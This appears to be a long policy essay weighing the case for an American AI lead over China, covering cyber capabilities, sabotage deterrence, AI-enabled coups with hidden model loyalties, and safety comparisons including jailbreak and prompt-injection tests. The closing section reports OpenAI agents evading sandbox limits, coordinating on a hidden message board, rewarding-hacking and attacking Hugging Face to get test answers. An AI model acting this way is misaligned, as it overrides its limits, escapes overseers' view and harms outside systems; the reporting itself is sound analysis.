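Developers describe several ways in which a better model could make a country more powerful.

* Cyber operations: the model finds flaws in a rival's software and exploits them. This is the quickest route, because it needs little besides compute.
* Weapons: better software improves drones that an army already has. Anthropic expects this to take weeks, but new kinds of weapons also need factories.
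* Research: AI scientists shorten the work of developing chips, medicines and materials.
* Growth: AI and robots do more of the work, and a larger economy can pay for a larger army.
* Recursive self-improvement: the model helps to build a better model, which speeds up everything else on this list.

Recursive self-improvement matters most for premise 2 because it could turn a temporary lead into a decisive one. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say that a competition has "momentum" when each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, a country whose AI is 5% better might gain an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. They think a country that is well ahead should keep competing, but that two countries that are level should cooperate, because a small lead gains little and each country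 can cancel the other's investment by matching it.

If the leader's advantage doesn't grow over time, a follower that is seven months behind gets each new capability seven months later. That delay is a disadvantage in a war, but it rarely decides the outcome.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest early case for premise 2 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000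 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War. He assumes that a billion automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least ten times. His conclusion depends heavily on that speed-up, as the table shows.

| Lead in AI models | Military lead if AI speeds up progress 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
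|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 2 years | About 6 years | About 18 years |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 24 months | 6 years | 20 years | 60 years |

If AI made research ten times faster, even the longest lead Anthropic hopes for would barely match the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow it down. The coalition had also built its better weapons and trained people to use them before the war, whereas a superintelligence would start with only designs. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots would build factories that produce more robots, until the leader had millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If AI improves itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be decisive, because the first superintelligence could disable a less advanced military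 by hacking it.

Part of Aschenbrenner's scenario has since become less speculative. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But faster AI research is only the first step in the scenario, and weapons development would not necessarily speed up by the same factor.

### Mythos Preview as evidence

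In 2024, Aschenbrenner had to argue for this premise mostly from history. Two years later, AI developers could cite an existing model as evidence. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Within weeks of starting to use it, Anthropic had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's own developers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of them were still unpatched when Anthropic described its tests, so anyone else with a similar model could have attacked software that most of the world uses. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

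The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up in a field already improving quickly. It completed 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. AISI also built two simulated company networks for models to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It completed the attack on the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

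Bauschard suggests asking whether any supposed lead works outside a test, favours attack or defence, and will survive the next release. Mythos Preview does well on the first question, since it found real flaws in real software. However, AISI's test networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, whereas a military network would have people trying to remove it.

The advantage also didn't last long, at least over other American companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the easier of AISI's networks in three of ten attempts. By June, sceptics discussed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

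The same AI model can be used for both cyberattack and defence. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million, to help software makers find and fix flaws in their products before attackers exploit them, and each patch removes a flaw that could be used in an attack. A government that keeps a browser flaw secret in order to exploit it leaves its own citizens exposed too.

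A hostile government with sole use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had a serious advantage. That advantage would have been decisive only if the government had done lasting damage before the patches arrived or used the time to build something better.

### Lead in what?

Bauschard objects more broadly to treating leadership in AI as one thing. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. China might also have better robots while the United States has better military software. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if Chinese AI could attack American weapons systems in ways that American AI could neither detect nor stop.

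Amodei implicitly replies that intelligence is general, so a country with enough AI geniuses can choose which fields to lead. That reply works for fields where a shortage of clever people limits progress.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Mazarr doubts that leading in AI would bring decisive power in most fields. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields years before others. In biology or strategic decision-making, he argues, causes are too tangled and chance matters too much for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps a lot, scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories still have to make things. On his account, there is no single moment when one country could dominate all the others.

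Mazarr's argument is strongest for laboratories and factories and weakest for cyber operations, where Mythos Preview improved abruptly and nobody had to build anything. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible when a rival's army and economy can be crippled through software alone.

### Factories, energy and adoption

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon", in which the country that best spreads AI through its economy wins. Anthropic partly agrees, conceding that China could make up for weaker models by using them more. Bauschard makes a similar point about drones, which need minerals, factories, electricity and trained units as well as good software.

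Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories to overcome such limits, but they might help China more than the United States. By his own figures, China added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. If robot factories doubled their output every year and China started with twice as much industry, a one-year American head start would only cancel China's advantage, and a six-month head start would leave China ahead. If output took three years to double, the United States would need a three-year head start to draw level. Export controls could lengthen the head start, but a lead in AI models would still have to be long compared with the time it takes to build things.

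Other strengths may compound too. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) finds that even modest advantages in how well a country absorbs the damage from AI accidents could become decisive over time. That would favour a country that adopts AI carefully over one that adopts it first, even if the early adopter had better models.

### How quickly capabilities spread

A decisive advantage has to last long enough for the leader to use it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any country could get that far ahead, since China has kept up so far.

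In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this record may be a poor guide. Once AI does all the work of AI research, the first country to reach that point might get far ahead before its rival reaches it.

China could still erase the lead through theft. Aschenbrenner thinks that someone could explain the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call, and that China already knows how to carry out large training runs. If its spies stole the model itself, China could use it to do AI research and start its own round of self-improvement. It might even finish first if it were willing to take fewer precautions. The more a lead depends on self-improving AI, the more it depends on keeping the model's files secret. China's supply of chips would still limit how many copies of a stolen model it could run.

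### Whether nuclear deterrence survives

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to one country dominating the others. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think powerful AI might be able to locate nuclear-armed submarines. Aschenbrenner adds that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched.

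An attacker would need all this to work almost perfectly the first time, without a full rehearsal. If a country had 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 99% of them, six would remain, enough to destroy several cities. The defender can also respond to better sensors by building more warheads or preparing to launch at the first warning. That preserves deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely.

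Amodei has a better reply, which is that a country might be taken over gradually, with no obvious moment to retaliate. But controlling a foreign population is hard even for a much stronger country. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban for twenty years and still left Afghanistan to them in 2021. Cheap surveillance and obedient drones might make occupation easier, though nobody has yet tried to run a hostile country that way.

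### Sabotage before the lead is complete

The argument so far assumes that the rival does nothing as it falls behind. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would be so passive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* begins from a strong version of premise 2. A state that builds superintelligence and controls it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, they are in danger anyway. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the project early, perhaps by secretly sabotaging training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. Governments that expect this would hesitate to bid for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

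The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being hit. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to strike first rather than to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want to make such threats more predictable through agreed warnings, gradual escalation and inspections. Their clearest red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help.

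Mazarr, who first criticised the plan with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), thinks the threat isn't credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf showed that such sites are vulnerable, but the attacks were far too limited to disable a superpower's AI industry. The data centres to be targeted may also be smaller than Hendrycks and Khoja assumed, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed too little compute to require a giant one.

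A government must also know when to strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says that such plans assume outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and intervene before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's supporters admit. A rival watching only public releases would have misjudged Anthropic's progress in 2026. The proposed red line, AI research without people, is also hard to identify, because AI agents already do much of OpenAI's research and no obvious event would mark the change.

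Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat. Some object that AI self-improvement might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years.

The threat of sabotage also gives a country little incentive to stop its AI programme, since it would lose roughly as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. It may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Mazarr worries more about what happens if both governments believe the threat. Each would watch the other obsessively for signs of a breakthrough, in a "hair-trigger balance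 of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without their plan.

### The bigger the prize, the greater the danger

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about that, the danger comes from premise 2 itself. A rival has reason to attack when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the leader's advantage becomes decisive, *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* is what the rival would lose by being dominated, and *C* is the cost of the conflict. If being dominated costs 100, a conflict costs 30 and an attack has an even chance of working, attacking makes sense once *p* exceeds 60%. If being dominated costs 200, the threshold falls to 30%. A Chinese official who feels about an American victory as Bessent does about a Chinese one has been given a very large *L*.

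Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the companies' work. A lead that Washington regards as a safety margin could therefore give Beijing a reason to act before it is too late. Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that everyone would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before someone gained a permanent lead.

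Chinese leaders do not yet seem to believe that leading in AI brings decisive power. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. China's decision to restrict imports of Nvidia's H20 chip fits that view. The danger would grow if Chinese leaders came to accept what American developers say about the stakes.

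An overwhelming lead might deter aggression once it exists, as Anthropic expects, but the rival's strongest reason to act comes earlier, while acting could still work. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The deal would reduce *L* if Beijing believed the promise, but nobody could enforce it after the United States had won. Amodei's 2024 hope that AI would help Chinese citizens remove the Party makes the promise harder to believe.

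Other RAND researchers would rather reduce what a rival could gain from an attack or a breakthrough in AI. Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States disperses and protects its data centres and keeps up in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the country to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race. Both plans depend on having time to detect a new threat and adapt to it. They make sense if AI brings temporary advantages, but would probably fail if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

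## Premise 3: An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one

Premise 3 is that the Chinese Communist Party would do much more harm with the power gained from a lead in AI than a democratic government would. Developers usually support this by describing what the Party might do, but a fair test also has to consider what might happen in the United States.

### Rule without enforcers

Dictators have always needed many people to help them rule. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That October, armed police in Leipzig faced some 70,000 demonstrators and did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Dictators are in even more danger from their colleagues than from crowds. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian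 leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

Powerful AI could reduce both dangers. Anthropic thinks AI may replace the enforcers who might refuse an order. Surveillance software can also monitor generals as closely as it monitors students, which would make a coup hard to organise. Amodei adds that the population would have no powerful AI of its own to defend itself.

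Such a regime might also outlast its founders. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how. Governments normally change because leaders die and their successors think differently. A regime run by AI could store exact copies of systems that hold its goals, compare the running systems with those copies, and restore any that had drifted. The paper argues that such institutions could last for millions of years if nobody from outside disrupted them.

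The claim that powerful AI would make autocracies permanent is a guess, because nobody has built the technology. Somebody would still have to maintain the AI, and an engineer who could change whose orders the military's drones obey would be more dangerous to a dictator than any general. The dictator would also have to trust the AI completely, which nobody knows how to do safely. If it turned on him, his regime would end, but his subjects probably wouldn't benefit. The argument supports the weaker claim that autocracies with powerful AI would likely be much harder to overthrow.

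### Xinjiang

The Party already uses such tools in Xinjiang, a region in western China. Police there run a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity or no longer using their front door. According to an internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China describes the camps as vocational centres and the policy as counter-terrorism.

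The system needed many people to run it. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year starting in 2016. Officers had to question the people on the lists, search their homes and guard the camps. Better AI could take over much of the reading and listening, and perhaps eventually some of the guarding, which would let the Party do the same to far more people.

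The Chinese authorities built their surveillance system with face recognition and databases years before ChatGPT, so an American lead in frontier models would not have prevented it.

### Harm inside China, harm abroad and worldwide rule

The evidence is strongest for harm to China's own people, and it extends beyond Xinjiang. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more face-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China. He also mentions a stronger view, that autocracy will become an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. On that view, the remedy is for the Party to lose power, which an American lead does not bring about.

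A democratic lead could do more to reduce harm to other countries. The evidence of this harm is fairly good but less dramatic. Beraja and his co-authors also studied trade in surveillance AI and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, particularly in years of unrest. American AI exports showed no such pattern. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that 51% of advanced democracies also used AI surveillance. Chinese companies supplied it to 63 countries and American companies to 32.

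Critics of Amodei point out that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself, and say other countries should ask instead whether it is aggressive. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and the United States has invaded several countries since. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that every autocracy wants to conquer other countries. But China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. It has also shown restraint at a time when American forces might intervene, so its record is weaker evidence of what it would do if they no longer could.

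There is hardly any direct evidence about permanent worldwide rule, because no state has ever come close to it. Such rule would require a decisive lead, a government that wanted to use that lead to rule permanently, and AI enforcers that stayed obedient for generations. Supporters of the argument can reply that an irreversible tyranny would be so bad that even a small chance of it matters. They are right, but this applies to any government with that much power, so an American lead would prevent a Chinese world dictatorship but could still lead to an American one.

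### Safety practice in China and the United States

Anthropic makes a separate claim, that Chinese developers are less careful. If so, a Chinese lead would be worse even if the Party had no bad intentions. Anthropic cites the following evidence:

* In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
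* DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in an American government test, compared with 8% for American models.
* In an independent assessment published in April 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

The first figure counts publications, so it leaves out any tests whose results a laboratory kept private or gave only to a regulator. Such secrecy is still a fault, because outsiders cannot check the tests.

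The American test is better evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, released it in September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the 94% result, CAISI combined malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse. It also found that AI agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

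CAISI belongs to a department with an interest in making Chinese AI look bad, but a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. However, the jailbreak test measured only whether a model helps a person who wants to do harm, not whether the model itself would escape control. The American models also came from two of the companies that do the most safety work. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had experts grade companies, and the grades differed at least as much between companies as between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, while the American companies xAI and Meta received a D, as did the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

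Chinese developers also face rules that American ones mostly don't. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to submit security assessments and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it is not supposed to answer. Many of the forbidden topics are political, so the rules protect the Party as well as the public. But the scope of the rules has been broadening, and an official framework published in September 2025 treats loss of control as a risk developers should prepare for.

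Chinese researchers work on that risk as well. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that a Chinese model had made a working copy of itself in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for one of Meta's. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the laboratory tested models for deception and self-replication. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 with its *Nature* paper on the model that September. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers worry about AI safety, but says this has not yet led to practices as good as those in American laboratories.

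Anthropic is probably right about misuse. There are no good comparative data on loss of control, and the best-known case of agents attacking systems nobody had asked them to attack involves OpenAI's agents. A stronger reason to expect more accidents under an authoritarian lead is that authoritarian officials punish people who report bad news. Before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Soviet officials kept a known flaw in the reactor's control rods from its operators. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. However, the Chinese government can order a company to stop, whereas Amodei had to ask in June 2026 for the US government to have the power to block a dangerous model.

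### Better on average

In its 2025 ratings, Freedom House gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9. Someone who had to give dangerous power to either a randomly chosen democracy or a randomly chosen autocracy should choose the democracy. But acting on the China argument would give unusual power to one particular government and a few companies, and they may be worse than the average democracy or become worse. The American score has fallen ten points since 2010, when it was 94.

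Democracies do better partly because they can correct themselves. For years, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. No Chinese court or legislature could have forced the Party to end such a programme. But the American correction required a leak and then took two more years, and a government that used powerful AI to stay in office might not give its opponents that much time.

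### Seizing power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy, and identifies three developments that would make this easier.

* Loyal replacements: a president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer needs people to join the coup.
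* Secret loyalties: someone at an AI company trains its models to serve him covertly. Military robots that run on these models pass every security test and then take his side.
* Exclusive access: a few people in a company or the government have AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and they use it to gain power until they can take over.

Proposed remedies include rules against using AI for coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing the best systems among several institutions. Another is for governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could corrupt all of it.

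Some safeguards against people using AI to seize power at home conflict with racing China. Secrecy protects the American lead from spies, but it also means fewer people can notice if an AI system has a hidden loyalty. A single national project might be faster than several competing companies, but it would give whoever ran it exclusive access to its AI. Adopting AI quickly in the armed forces would strengthen them against China but leave fewer people who could refuse an illegal order.

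A coup of this kind would also make loss of control more likely. One participant in the online discussion of the report argued that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep that AI in check. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that a would-be dictator in Washington has to get past courts, state governments, journalists and rival companies, whereas in Beijing one party already controls nearly all of these. Power is therefore already concentrated in China, while an American lead only risks concentrating it. This is a good answer as long as those obstacles remain, but *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI could remove them without anyone having to repeal a law.

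*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post written by an AI safety researcher after a discussion with Altman, objects to the idea that the "good guys must win". The post credits America's success to checks and balances rather than to saintly or brilliant presidents, and concludes that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. This is a reason to prefer American institutions to China's, but also to worry about any American lead that depends on concentrating power in a few hands.

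### Amodei's limits

Amodei shares much of this worry. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which is necessary but can attack the body it protects, and he notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He argues that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, but that existing law may not be enough to prevent it. For example, the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would therefore support new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

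He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", and that a handful of officials might be able to use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants people to watch AI companies closely, since some could use their products to manipulate millions of customers.

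The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate against foreign autocracies. Anthropic also supplies Claude to classified government networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose products US immigration officers use to find migrants. The Decoder accepts that this does not break Amodei's rules, but the arrangement shows how hard it is for a supplier to keep foreign and domestic uses separate.

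### The dispute with the Pentagon

Within weeks of that essay, Amodei had to defend two of his limits against his own government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

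On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts.

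| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | A label under a military procurement law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | A label under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Grounds for the label | Arbitrary, with no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | "Ample support" for a national security risk |
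| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond first | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The appeals court noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once blocked tasks for government users (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply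 chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious democratic argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an armed force cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The Pentagon's request for all lawful uses also does not prove that it planned to spy on Americans.

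Anthropic answered that it wanted a contract term, not a veto over operations. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a product can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth went much further, threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Lin found both his threats and the continuing contract talks inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Even if the appeals court is right about the law, trying to cut a company off from all government contractors because it kept a limit on domestic surveillance gives other companies a strong reason not to ask for such a limit.

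That is the best evidence against trusting this government with powerful AI just because it is democratic. But the case is also evidence for trusting the system around the government. Anthropic publicly refused a president's demand, sued him and won in one court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In China in 2020, the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the stock market listing of his company, Ant Group. He disappeared from public view for months and could not expect a court to help him.

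But American courts may be least useful when the stakes are highest. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict. Supporters of the China argument describe the competition itself as close to a permanent emergency. If judges accept that description, they will defer to the executive for as long as the competition lasts.

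Government lawyers maintain that Lin's ruling doesn't affect the other label because the two labels rest on different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company complained that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

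A victory in court would clear Anthropic's name but wouldn't restore its limits. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many others had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal can't keep AI out of domestic surveillance. Congress could ban its use there, which would also take the decision away from Hegseth and Amodei.

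## Premise 4: The leader can control what it builds

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms partly because Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. The China argument depends on developers keeping control of AI far more capable than Claude, because if they can't, it hardly matters which country was ahead.

A company can warn about loss of control and also insist that democracies build first without contradicting itself, though critics often say otherwise. But the more likely developers are to lose control, the worse a Chinese lead would have to be to justify building. It is also harder to show that an owner could control AI if the AI would give that owner more power.

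### What the developers say

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that there was ample evidence that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control", and in the same essay he wanted democracies to build fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". By November he wanted to slow down, but still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Similarly, OpenAI's Altman wrote in 2024 that the future of AI would be either democratic or authoritarian, and two years later OpenAI reported that AI agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

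Neither company considers disaster certain. Amodei rejects the theory that training inevitably makes strong AI seek power. He says it mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. He worries instead that some of the many odd behaviours trained models develop will be persistent and destructive, and that tests may miss them because models can behave differently under different circumstances. He writes that misalignment has a "measurable probability", but does not give a figure.

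Researchers outside the companies disagree widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. It also quotes a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

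### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2023 the evidence came mostly from theory and small experiments. By September 2026 two real developments had convinced Amodei to call for slower progress. One was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training research models in May and June that it never meant to release. Many of the agents running on these models were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board. In July, during tests of their hacking ability, they used the board to organise attacks on OpenAI's research systems and on Hugging Face, where they were trying to find answers to the test.

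About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Those figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the company still had not disclosed everything.

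OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour largely to training. Some agents had learned to cheat on tasks, and training rewarded the cheating, which became more common as training went on. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At least one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but carried on to get the solution. The attacks did not improve the agents' scores, because the agents had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test.

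OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not realise what this meant. Engineers rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly reported it.

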